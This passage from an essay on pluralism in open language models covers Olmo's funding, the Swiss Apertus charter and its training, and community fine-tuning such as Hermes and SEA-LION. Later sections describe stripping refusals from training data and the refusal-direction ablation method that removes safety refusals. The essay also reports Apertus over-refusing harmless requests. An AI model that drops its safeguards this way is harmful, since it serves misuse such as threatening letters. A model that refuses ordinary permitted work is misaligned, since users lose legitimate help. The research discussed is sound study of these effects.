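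People who dislike Olmo's answers can also make their own version by replacing the example answers and retraining the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues ran this step on 256 chips for 36 hours per attempt. At their rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one attempt would cost about $18,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the whole training run. A church federation or a trade union could afford that, but it would still need engineers and a very large number of example answers. The cheapest way to get the answers would be to generate them with a company's model, as Ai2 did.

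Publishing experiments also saves other builders money by sparing them from repeating exploratory work, which Ai2 estimates can take up 82 per cent of a training effort. These savings encourage builders to follow the same recipe, much as they did with the Pile. The Apertus team, for instance, reused some of OLMo's prompts, and the company Thinking Machines offers the Tülu 3 data as an example in its training service.

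Some organisations choose Olmo because it is open. Nextcloud makes collaboration software for customers that include Germany's federal government. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* reports that the firm now supplies Olmo 3 alongside its software and gives it a green rating, its best for ethical AI. A green rating requires open-source software, public training data and weights that users can run on their own machines. It does not depend on the positions a model takes in its answers. Nextcloud's customers mostly use such models to summarise email, draft text and find facts in their documents, so they have little reason to ask for different values.

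### Departures and the next Olmo

Ai2 gives its models away, so it depends on funders to pay for new ones. In March 2026 its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced that he was leaving after two and a half years. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Peter Clark, a founding member, took over as interim chief executive.

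Later that month GeekWire reported that Farhadi was joining Microsoft's "superintelligence" team, along with Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's work on models that handle images; Sophie Lebrecht, the former chief operating officer; and Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo and was one of the lead researchers on the $152 million project. People with knowledge of the situation said that model builders were leaving partly because the Allen fund was expected to shift towards applied AI. Ai2 already had full funding for its 2026 programmes, so any cut to its work on language models would probably not show until 2027.

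A wealthy donor gave Ai2 the permanent staff and budget that BigScience lacked, but the donor's fund may come to prefer climate tools to language models. Applied work does attract money. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change.

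Ai2 has nevertheless continued to build language models. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead its research, and in May 2026 the institute began using a new cluster of Nvidia chips. Much of its recent work makes training cheaper. Olmo Hybrid combines attention layers, which can look up details in earlier text, with recurrent layers, which carry forward a compact summary of it. It matched the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49 per cent fewer training tokens.

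The small Olmicro models, which use a similar design, are cheap enough for many university groups to train. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Researchers could also avoid the cost of pretraining and use the 1,707 checkpoints Ai2 released to test how a different set of example answers changes a model's values.

On 1 December 2026 the institute released DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters that finds and reads sources before answering. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* explains that the agent practised on a stored collection of web pages, which reduced search fees in one experiment from $4,548 to $17.52. Ai2 trained it without distillation, rewarding the agent's own attempts instead of using a stronger model's answers. A nonprofit can therefore sometimes do without a company's example answers, although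 grading criteria are much easier to write for a factual search than for a question about immigration.

In October 2026 Ai2 announced that its next Olmo model was in pretraining. The model has a hybrid design that is also a "mixture of experts", meaning that each token passes through only some of the model's components, which makes a large model cheaper to train and run. The announcement did not give the model's size or release date. Ai2 has also published software for training large models of this type. Olmo researchers have been asking scientists what they need from future models. These conversations may well make the next Olmo better at chemistry, but are unlikely to change how it answers questions about abortion.

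## Apertus: a public model trained on a Swiss charter of values

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team wrote a charter for the model's answers and then trained the model on it, whereas BigScience had written its charter for its researchers.

According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia chips, prompted the project. The team wanted to show that researchers could train a large model responsibly and in the public interest. Values were also part of the case for a Swiss model. In the slides for a talk, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026), project co-leader Imanol Schlag warns that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals".

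### Opt-outs and languages

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied website owners' opt-outs retroactively. They checked which sites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from older crawls. If a newspaper began blocking crawlers in 2024, for example, they also removed its articles from 2015. By Schlag's count, the rule removed 8 per cent of the English data and 4 per cent of the rest.

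FineWeb-2 supplied most of the 1,811 languages in the pretraining corpus. Post-training included 46,000 examples in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers. Few companies would have a commercial reason to cover the language's six written varieties. This coverage extends what the model can do, but it does not guarantee that the model will express different opinions in Romansh than in English.

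Only 226 of the 4.2 million example answers were about the charter, while nearly 300,000 came from WildChat. Training on the charter could therefore change Apertus much only at the next stage, when the model learned which answers were better.

### What the charter covers

The Swiss AI Charter is just over two pages long and has 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. Hernández-Cano and colleagues drew on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. Several articles would suit almost any chatbot. Article 1 covers clear and accurate answers, Article 4 covers refusal of harmful requests, and Article 11 covers honesty about what an AI is. Article 10 requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans".

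Two articles are closer to Swiss political tradition. Article 5 covers handling conflicts between values openly, and Article 7 covers supporting fair group decisions. Both concern how to deal with disagreement, so a model could follow either faithfully while leaning towards more immigration or less.

### From charter to training

The team scored answers against the charter only for questions on which people's values differ. They began with prompts that Ai2 had collected for OLMo 2 and used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model to pick out the ideologically controversial ones.

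To check the sorting, volunteers at the two universities labelled 800 prompts. The classifier matched their labels 73 per cent of the time. Even the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of the prompts, so people also find it hard to say what counts as controversial. The classifier's mistakes still matter, because the team scored answers to ordinary prompts with an existing model based on Meta's Llama. The charter therefore had no role in scoring answers to a controversial prompt that the classifier mistook for an ordinary one.

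After adding prompts from two other collections, one made up of conversations about values and disputed topics, the team had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 ordinary ones.

Three Qwen models and two Llama models then answered each controversial prompt, sometimes in the voice of an invented person and sometimes in that of a persona based on the charter. Apertus, which had so far learned only from example answers, wrote ten more answers.

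Qwen3-32B then acted as the judge. The team gave it the full charter, the question and one answer, and told it to reply with only a score from 1 to 9. They then averaged the nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of taking the most likely one. If the judge put 60 per cent on 7 and 40 per cent on 8, the answer scored 7.4. To rank the five best answers more reliably, the team also had the judge compare them in pairs.

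### Training on the ranks

The training method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), converts scores into ranks. An answer's rank *R* is the share of Apertus's own ten answers to the same prompt that scored no higher. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this loss, averaged over many answers:

loss = (*R* − *b* log *Z* − *b* log(*p*₁ / *p*₀))²

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the model gave the answer before this stage, *p*₁ is the probability it gives now, and *b* controls how far the model may move from where it started. *Z* depends only on *b*:

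*Z* = *b*(e^(1/*b*) − 1)

The loss is zero when *p*₁ / *p*₀ equals e^(*R*/*b*) / *Z*, so each rank has its own target ratio. Answers near the top should become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose Apertus writes ten answers to the prompt "Should Switzerland admit fewer immigrants?" The best sets out the arguments about housing, wages and asylum fairly and scores 7.4. The second-best sets out the same arguments more vaguely and scores 7.1. The third argues for cutting immigration and scores 6.8. Their ranks are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

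Hernández-Cano and colleagues divided *b* by the length of the answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that setting, the target is for the first answer to become 33 times as likely as before, the second 1.2 times as likely, and the third about a twenty-fourth as likely. A short run with small adjustments will move the model only part of the way to these targets, but Apertus still learns to answer more like the best of its own attempts.

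The ranks would be the same if the three scores were 7.40, 7.39 and 7.38, so a small quirk in the judge's scoring can have a large effect. QRPO also ranks the Llama and Qwen answers against Apertus's ten. If a Llama answer beats them all, it gets the top rank and Apertus learns to imitate it. Training can therefore only use the charter to select among answers that these models happen to write, and can't reward an argument that a Catholic bishop or a Swiss farmer would make if none of the models makes it.

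The team also tested the judge's scores by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several steps and checking whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge can recognise a deteriorating answer, at least when the same model made it worse, but not that it would rank two decent answers about immigration in the same order as Swiss readers of the charter would.

### How democratic was it?

Supporters have described Apertus in democratic terms. Public AI Inference Utility's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025) calls the model the product of a "rigorous, publicly accountable process". In USI's *Apertus*, the director of a research institute in Lugano says the aim was for answers to match "the principles of Swiss democracy".

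The main evidence of public support is a survey of 163 Swiss residents. They read each article and said how far chatbots should follow it. These are the shares who chose "always" or "definitely", and the shares who gave any positive answer:

| Article | Always or definitely | Any positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 75.2% | 93.0% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1% | 96.8% |
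| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3% | 91.4% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 97.8% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 92.5% |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 61.8% | 88.1% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 87.5% |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6% | 90.7% |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5% | 86.0% |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2% | 91.3% |
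| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1% | 88.5% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 per cent, excluding people who were neutral or unsure, and conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. But few people are likely to want chatbots to be inaccurate, rude or dangerous, and the survey included only people living in Switzerland, so it can't show whether Germans or Brazilians would have agreed less.

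In a second task, respondents ranked the principles by importance. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first, and ranked value conflicts, group decisions and long-term thinking among the least important. The articles on value conflicts and group decisions have the most to do with pluralism and owe the most to Swiss political tradition, but they mattered relatively little to the Swiss residents surveyed.

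The respondents also judged a finished text. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup et al., 2026) discusses how a country should write such a document, using Denmark as an example. It borrows Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from exercises staged to legitimise a decision already made, through consultation with no duty to act on the results, up to real control. The Apertus survey was consultation at most, since researchers drafted the charter and were not obliged to change it.

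It would be unfair to blame the drafters for writing the first version without a democratic mandate, since, as Beltoft and colleagues point out, no one can have a mandate to design a process before it exists. It matters more whether people can change the text later and whether it records who disagreed. Beltoft and colleagues suggest marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and printing minority versions of the contested ones next to the main text. In the Swiss survey, about 6 per cent opposed Article 6, under which a chatbot should educate without giving licensed professional advice. People who can't afford a lawyer may have good reasons to want more than that, but the survey records their objection only as part of a small percentage.

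Opening a charter to everyone could let trolls or organised campaigns take it over. Beltoft and colleagues simulated this with artificial participants. The text stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee that made the final decisions acted in good faith. Preventing a takeover then depends on choosing the committee well, and much of the power also lies in that choice.

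Other projects have let the public help draft a model's principles. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model aligned to the Public AI constitutional project, which invites contributions and debate, though its developers call full adherence an aspiration. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an experiment, published in 2023, in which Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn up with public input. That model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own text. In this experiment, Anthropic gave the public more influence over the wording of the principles than the Swiss institutions gave it over the wording of their charter.

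The Swiss team said in 2025 that it planned to open the charter to other institutions, communities and stakeholders through a "democratized process". In May 2026, Schlag described the text as reflecting "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". EPFL's AI Center has run a four-day citizens' assembly on AI to write proposals for political authorities, with a panel as representative as practical limits allowed. A similar panel could rewrite the charter if the team agreed to be bound by the result.

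### Version 1.5: most of the gain came without the charter

The same institutions released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, which can process images and audio and has an optional mode for longer reasoning. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the Swiss AI Charter is now the Apertus Charter, and the new model follows it more closely.

The technical report gives a more complicated picture. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, scored both models on a charter-alignment benchmark after each stage of post-training:

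| After this stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| Preference training for general quality | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Training on the charter | 66.7 | Left out of the release |

Preference training raised the scores by 22.5 and 21.3 points, although the judge used at that stage did not have the charter. It rated answers for helpfulness and, in part of the larger model's training, for truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The charter stage then added 9.9 points to the smaller model's score. The larger model scored 72.2 without a charter stage.

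Most of what the benchmark measures therefore seems to come from ordinary assistant training. Companies train their models for the same qualities, with more data and more money, so I expect a good company model to score about as well. Running Qwen, Gemma and Claude through the same benchmark would test this directly. If they matched Apertus, the charter would still be useful as a public statement of what an assistant should do, but it wouldn't distinguish Apertus's values from theirs.

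The method of charter training has changed too. Xu and colleagues replaced QRPO with self-distillation policy optimization. Apertus answers a prompt, and a newer Qwen model reads the answer and the charter, then suggests how to improve the answer, for example by mentioning a helpline or explaining a refusal more politely. The training software adds this advice to the prompt and records how the probability of each word in the original answer changes. It then trains Apertus to give similar probabilities without seeing the advice. The whole run took two hours for the smaller model.

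This stage uses 8,354 safety prompts, far fewer than the 72,698 controversial ones in the first version. The team also tried PRISM, the collection of conversations about values and disputed topics from the first version, but found that the safety prompts aligned the model best. Choosing them makes sense if the goal is to raise the charter score, but it means the stage named after the charter now deals more with dangerous requests than with political disagreement.

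The team also considered mathematical performance when making its choices. Apertus followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers than when it took advice from Alibaba's Qwen, with win rates of 73.2 and 67.4 per cent. But self-criticism lowered its mathematics performance by about 3 per cent, so the team kept Qwen as judge. They also dropped the charter stage from the 70-billion-parameter model because it seemed to damage its mathematics. After the release, they traced the damage to inconsistent settings in the software that splits text into tokens. Once this was fixed, the charter stage improved the larger model's charter score by 2.4 per cent and left most other abilities unchanged.

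The team has compared a charter-trained model with an otherwise identical one, a comparison BigScience could not offer for BLOOM. But a charter score doesn't show whether a model became more conservative, more secular or more willing to criticise the government. Outsiders can test this because the team published the smaller model both before and after the charter stage. A researcher could ask both versions the same political questions, such as those in the questionnaires that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. Any consistent difference would probably come from the charter training.

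Xu and colleagues found that preference and charter training made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Users may notice these refusals, for example when they ask how to "kill" a frozen computer program, before they notice values such as a commitment to federalism.

### Who puts Apertus in front of the public

The universities publish the model and leave most services to others. Public AI, a nonprofit, is the official international provider and runs a free chatbot. Its main chat page uses the 70-billion-parameter model, the version trained without the charter stage.

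Current AI, a partnership founded at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI. It built an experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, on Apertus in seven weeks. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Current AI chose the model for the provenance of its data, its openness, its governance and its language abilities, and does not list the model's moral or political positions among the reasons.

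Alpha Chat still reflects a view of how people should relate to machines. It doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting. It shows them how much time and energy they have used, and lets them delete all their data with one click. EPFL does not operate Alpha Chat, and Current AI made these choices in the application. The organisation that runs a chatbot can shape users' experience quite a lot without retraining the model.

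Users may now gain some influence over Apertus. In September 2026, the Swiss company Proton began offering Apertus 1.5 in its assistant, Lumo. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users can volunteer feedback, which the researchers will use to develop the model. Until then, the team had trained Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback", according to Schlag's slides.

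This should make Apertus more useful, but it isn't a vote on the charter. Proton's customers care more about privacy than most people, and those who volunteer feedback are a self-selected group among them. A complaint about a confusing answer is also little evidence of whether the user would change Article 7.

### The first year of use

Apertus had more than four million downloads on Hugging Face after a year, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models, including a version of Singapore's SEA-LION.

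The best-documented uses of Apertus rely on its privacy and language coverage. The canton of Ticino decided to use it to translate administrative documents, and the canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Basel news outlet, Bajour, that runs the model on its own computers. Its journalists search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. This could help local democracy a good deal, though it examines the politicians' opinions rather than the model's.

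Performance limits the use of Apertus elsewhere. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, and found version 1.5 better at following instructions and at declining to answer when it lacks information. But it still lagged on faithfulness, which requires the sources to support every part of an answer. Liip told Swissinfo that it had not used Apertus in client projects. A specialist at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

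The gap extends to knowledge of Switzerland. Xu and colleagues report that their 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 per cent on a test of Swiss regional knowledge that the Apertus team wrote, while Google's Gemma 4, which has less than half as many parameters, scored 77.8 per cent. Apertus beat the other fully open models in its class except K2-V2, from Abu Dhabi.

Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, according to the official roadmap, and Schlag expects a model up to ten times larger. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about this. A larger model would need more, which may give Swiss researchers and politicians a more practical reason to argue about Apertus than its charter does.

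## Community fine-tuning of models made by companies

Most groups that want their own model download a company's open-weight model and fine-tune it, rather than train one from scratch or start from a public one like Apertus. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on other data. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, people call the result a derivative.

Fine-tuning a company's model costs less than training a new one because it keeps most of what the company built. Its usefulness for pluralism therefore depends on whether it changes the model's values.

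### Which models people start from

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, worked out how many of each month's new derivatives came from each family of models:

| Starting model | Earlier share of new derivatives | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 1% in January 2024 | 69% |
| Meta's Llama | 44% at its peak in August 2024 | 11% |
| Google's Gemma | About 10% from May 2025 | About 10% |
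| European models, mainly from the French company Mistral | 58% in January 2024 | 4% |

Qwen's rise began in earnest with a September 2024 release, and from May 2025 at least 40 per cent of new derivatives were based on it. Its developer, Alibaba, publishes many small models that people can run and retrain on modest hardware, which probably explains much of Qwen's lead.

These figures depend on which derivatives are counted. People who upload a derivative can add a tag that names its parent. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its parent is on their list of about 1,500 language models and the derivative has more than five downloads. They leave out copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer.

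Looser counting methods give higher totals for derivative models. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* shows how such a gap can arise. It reports an earlier count of about 113,000 models with a Qwen base and 200,000 with a Qwen tag of any kind.

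The August report, which Constellation Research quotes, also lists 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and less than a quarter as many derivatives of Llama as of Qwen. Google does much better in this report than in Lambert and Brand's figures, probably because its total includes older models, such as BERT, that classify text but can't hold a conversation.

These counts do not distinguish models tuned for a task, such as sorting invoices, from models tuned to have a different moral outlook. Few derivatives serve neglected languages. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that over 75 per cent of the models that list any language list English, while 4.4 per cent list Chinese, the next most common.

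### Hermes: a model that takes the user's side

Nous Research, which began as an online group of volunteers and is now a venture-funded American company, has fine-tuned other companies' models since 2023. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes the company's main series, Hermes, as "neutrally-aligned". Hermes is meant to follow instructions exactly, without moral objections, and adopt whatever worldview its system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) describes. This is close to what Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism.

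Teknium and colleagues argue that a language model can do very little by itself, so safeguards belong in the applications people build around it. This works for a bank's chatbot, because the bank can add its own checks, but someone who runs Hermes at home to write threatening letters can use the model without any.

Teknium and colleagues made Hermes 3 by fine-tuning three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 390 million tokens of data, from which they had removed refusals. They favored conversations generated by the strongest available models, so other companies' assistants wrote some of the example answers. Training the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, on these answers took 2,086 chip-hours, compared with the 30.84 million that Meta reported for training the original. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 used for its estimates, the 2,086 chip-hours would cost about $4,200.

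Hermes 4 used far more data, about 19 billion tokens, and its largest model used 34 times as many chip-hours. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025, *Hermes 4 Technical Report*) used language models to turn web pages from DCLM and FineWeb into exercises. For example, a model might rewrite a Wikipedia article as a rap song, write a question that calls for an analysis of the song, and then answer it. Another model then judged the answer. Using DCLM is somewhat circular, because its quality filter was trained to recognize good text partly from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection Teknium had made earlier.

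To measure refusals, Nous's staff wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories of request that companies' models often refuse, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals. A higher score generally means fewer refusals, but in three categories, including suicide and human trafficking, refusing raises the score. Even Nous's version of neutrality therefore has moral limits that its staff chose. The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering, compared with 21.7 for Llama 3.1 and 11.3 for GPT-5.

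The 14-billion-parameter version gives a cleaner comparison. Nous and Alibaba both started from the same Qwen3 base model and post-trained it separately. These are their scores with reasoning switched on:

| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Alibaba's Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (higher generally means fewer) | 74.3 | 42.2 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Recall of obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 5.5 | 5.6 |
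| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 74.8 | 91.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 55.4 | 77.5 |

Two companies with different ideas about when an assistant should refuse requests trained assistants from the same base model. The assistants behaved very differently but had almost exactly the same amount of knowledge. Hermes was worse at mathematics and at following precise instructions, so the change had drawbacks. The table does not measure political leanings, and a model that will write a speech for either side can still favour one of them when a user asks for its opinion.

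Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a later version of Hermes that started from a model by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and was trained on pooled computers. Nous claims that this version has the best refusal score of any popular model. Nous's priorities may now be shifting. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) reports on new funding for an agent, which is software that uses a model to carry out tasks.

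### OpenAssistant and Aya: volunteers write the answers

Nous's staff chose the data for Hermes, but OpenAssistant, which the German nonprofit LAION organised in 2023, got its data from volunteers. One of the project's leaders was Yannic Kilcher, who had earlier trained an EleutherAI model on 4chan posts. On the OpenAssistant website, people could write a question, answer someone else's question as the assistant, or rank other people's answers. Andreas Köpf and colleagues reported that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

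The project had many contributors, but they were not very varied. About 70 per cent of the messages were in English or Spanish. In a survey of 226 contributors, nearly nine in ten were men, and the median age was 26. But contributors wrote and ranked the answers themselves, which gave them more direct influence over an assistant's values than BigScience's volunteers had over BLOOM's.

OpenAssistant trained several models on this data, including versions of EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's Llama. The data stayed in use longer than the models, but later developers did not always want the volunteers' opinions. For Olmo 3, Ai2 kept only the volunteers' questions and discarded their answers, which showed what they thought a good assistant would say.

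Cohere For AI, the nonprofit research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, ran the Aya project. About 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote or corrected some 204,000 questions and answers in 65 languages. The lab combined these with a much larger amount of translated and reused data to fine-tune mT5, a multilingual model from Google.

The first Aya model, released in 2024, covered 101 languages, more than twice as many as BLOOMZ, because it was built on mT5, which Google had pretrained on 101 languages. A few months later Cohere For AI released Aya 23, which used Cohere's newer and stronger Command models and covered 23 languages. The volunteers' answers in the other languages still existed, but the lab had decided to concentrate the model's limited capacity on fewer languages. For Yoruba speakers who had contributed to Aya, whether the model covered their language depended more on the choice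 of base model than on what the volunteers had written.

### SEA-LION: one region, many bases

AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, makes SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asian languages. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of AI, complains that language models were developed around the US West Coast and China and "reflect those worldviews". According to Computer Weekly, earlier versions of SEA-LION were meant to give the region its own AI capability.

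AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch in 2023. It has since built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss Apertus. Tjhi said one reason for choosing Gemma was that its tokenizer, the software that splits text into fragments, worked better for the region's languages. A tokenizer made mainly for English may break a Burmese word into many pieces, which makes the language slower and more expensive to process.

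Alibaba Cloud reports that the first Qwen version was trained on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, equal to about 0.3 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba had already used for Qwen3. But AI Singapore lists only training on example answers for this version, so the amount of regional text used is uncertain.

A newer version, from May 2026, relies on Alibaba even more. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* explains that the team started from Qwen3.6 and post-trained it only by distillation and merging models. The teacher was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. In this form of distillation, the smaller model learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. For example, if the teacher gives "respected" a 70 per cent probability and "outdated" 5 per cent as the next word in a Malay sentence about the monarchy, SEA-LION learns to prefer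 "respected" by about the same margin.

AI Singapore decided which languages and prompts to use and how to test the result. Linguists and native speakers adapted English tests to local languages, and another test covers cultural knowledge. An OpenAI model scores the conversations. A model can know how people in the Philippines treat their elders, and do well on all of these tests, without giving the advice a Filipino grandmother would give. AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned the model for safety, so the remaining refusals come largely from Alibaba's training.

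The Apertus version shows that a community can adapt a public model in the same way. Featherless AI's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026) says that AI Singapore trained the 8-billion-parameter Apertus assistant on a further 6.4 million pairs of instructions and answers, while the Swiss team had used 4.2 million. This extra training could have weakened the effect of the Swiss charter, and scoring the model on the charter benchmark would show by how much.

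### What a little training can change

Experiments on other models also suggest that fine-tuning changes an assistant's manner more easily than its knowledge. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style but had hardly become more accurate on subjects that the training answers didn't cover. Using a better base model helped much more than adding training answers.

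Refusals can change without any further training. Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models in 2024. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it read harmful requests and then harmless ones. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a direction *r*, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the model's activity *x*:

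*x′* = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

If *x* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the model loses only the part of *x* that points along *r*. After this change, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and their scores on most ability tests barely moved.

Hobbyists now use this method and others to publish "uncensored" versions of popular models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of these are based on Chinese models, mostly Qwen. Their makers seem to choose Qwen because it is popular rather than because it is Chinese. These versions give users a real choice, but mostly only about whether the assistant refuses requests.

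Changing a model's political leaning takes more data, and the evidence on how well it works is mixed. In 2023 Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites and Reddit. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted in the expected direction, but most shifts were small. Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's original leaning is hard to change this way.

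David Rozado had more success with GPT-3.5, a newer model. In work published in 2024, he used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make left-wing and right-wing versions of it, each trained on roughly seven million tokens of text. The left-wing text included articles from *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and the right-wing text included articles from *National Review*. On standard political tests, each version scored on the intended side. GPT-3.5 may have shifted further than GPT-2 because it was already an assistant that could follow a line of argument. However, these tests mostly make a model choose among fixed answers, and a model that gives conservative answers on them may still give ordinary advice much as before.

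A political magazine or a diocese could assemble seven million tokens of text. If Rozado's result carries over to open-weight models, a community could get an assistant that takes its side in an argument without having its own pretraining corpus. It would still have to decide what its side is and collect enough writing that expresses it.

Censorship is harder to remove completely. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 of these topics, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new model answered these questions and still reasoned as well as the original.

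Can Rager and colleagues later examined a 70-billion-parameter version. To find topics the model avoided, they wrote the start of its reply so that it would continue with a list of forbidden subjects. At full precision, the model showed little censorship. But when they quantised it, which means storing its parameters less precisely so the model fits on a smaller computer, some refusals in line with Chinese government policy came back. People who run models at home usually quantise them, so they may get a more censored model than the one its makers tested.

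This 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1, and it picked up R1's censorship from them. Choosing an American base model therefore gives a community little protection if a Chinese company's model writes the answers used for fine-tuning, and the reverse is presumably also true.

Checking the answers for opinions may not be enough either. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told an OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, and the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. A group that fine-tunes a base model on answers from the company's own version of it could pick up preferences in the same way, and nobody reading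 the answers would notice.

### Depending on a supplier

A company's licence applies to every derivative. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 forbids certain uses and requires developers to include a "Built with Llama" notice and begin a derivative's name with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 3 allow the company to restrict use that it believes breaks its rules. Qwen3, like Pythia, has the much freer Apache 2.0 licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with rules on acceptable use were replacing freer ones among the models people download. It also found that 7 per cent of downloads were of models at least two steps removed from the original. The makers of these models may have to obey several licences.

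No licence obliges a company to release its next model. Hermes 4 came out in August 2025, but its two larger versions still used Llama 3.1, which was by then a year old. Qwen's future is also uncertain. Its technical lead, Lin Junyang, resigned suddenly in March 2026, according to an account that Willison quotes. The Next Web reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, and that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the country's best ones. A community can keep the copies it has, but they will gradually fall behind newer models.

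Fine-tuners also can't inspect most of the data used to train the models they build on. If a version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's model gives an odd answer about the South China Sea, AI Singapore can search its own training data, but not Alibaba's. With the version built on Apertus, AI Singapore could search the pretraining data as well.

Some members of Congress want to bar Chinese AI from government use on security grounds. If a ban passed and covered derivatives, a federal agency might have to give up Hermes 4.3, an American product, because ByteDance trained its base model.

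### Would many cheap versions be better than a few public models?

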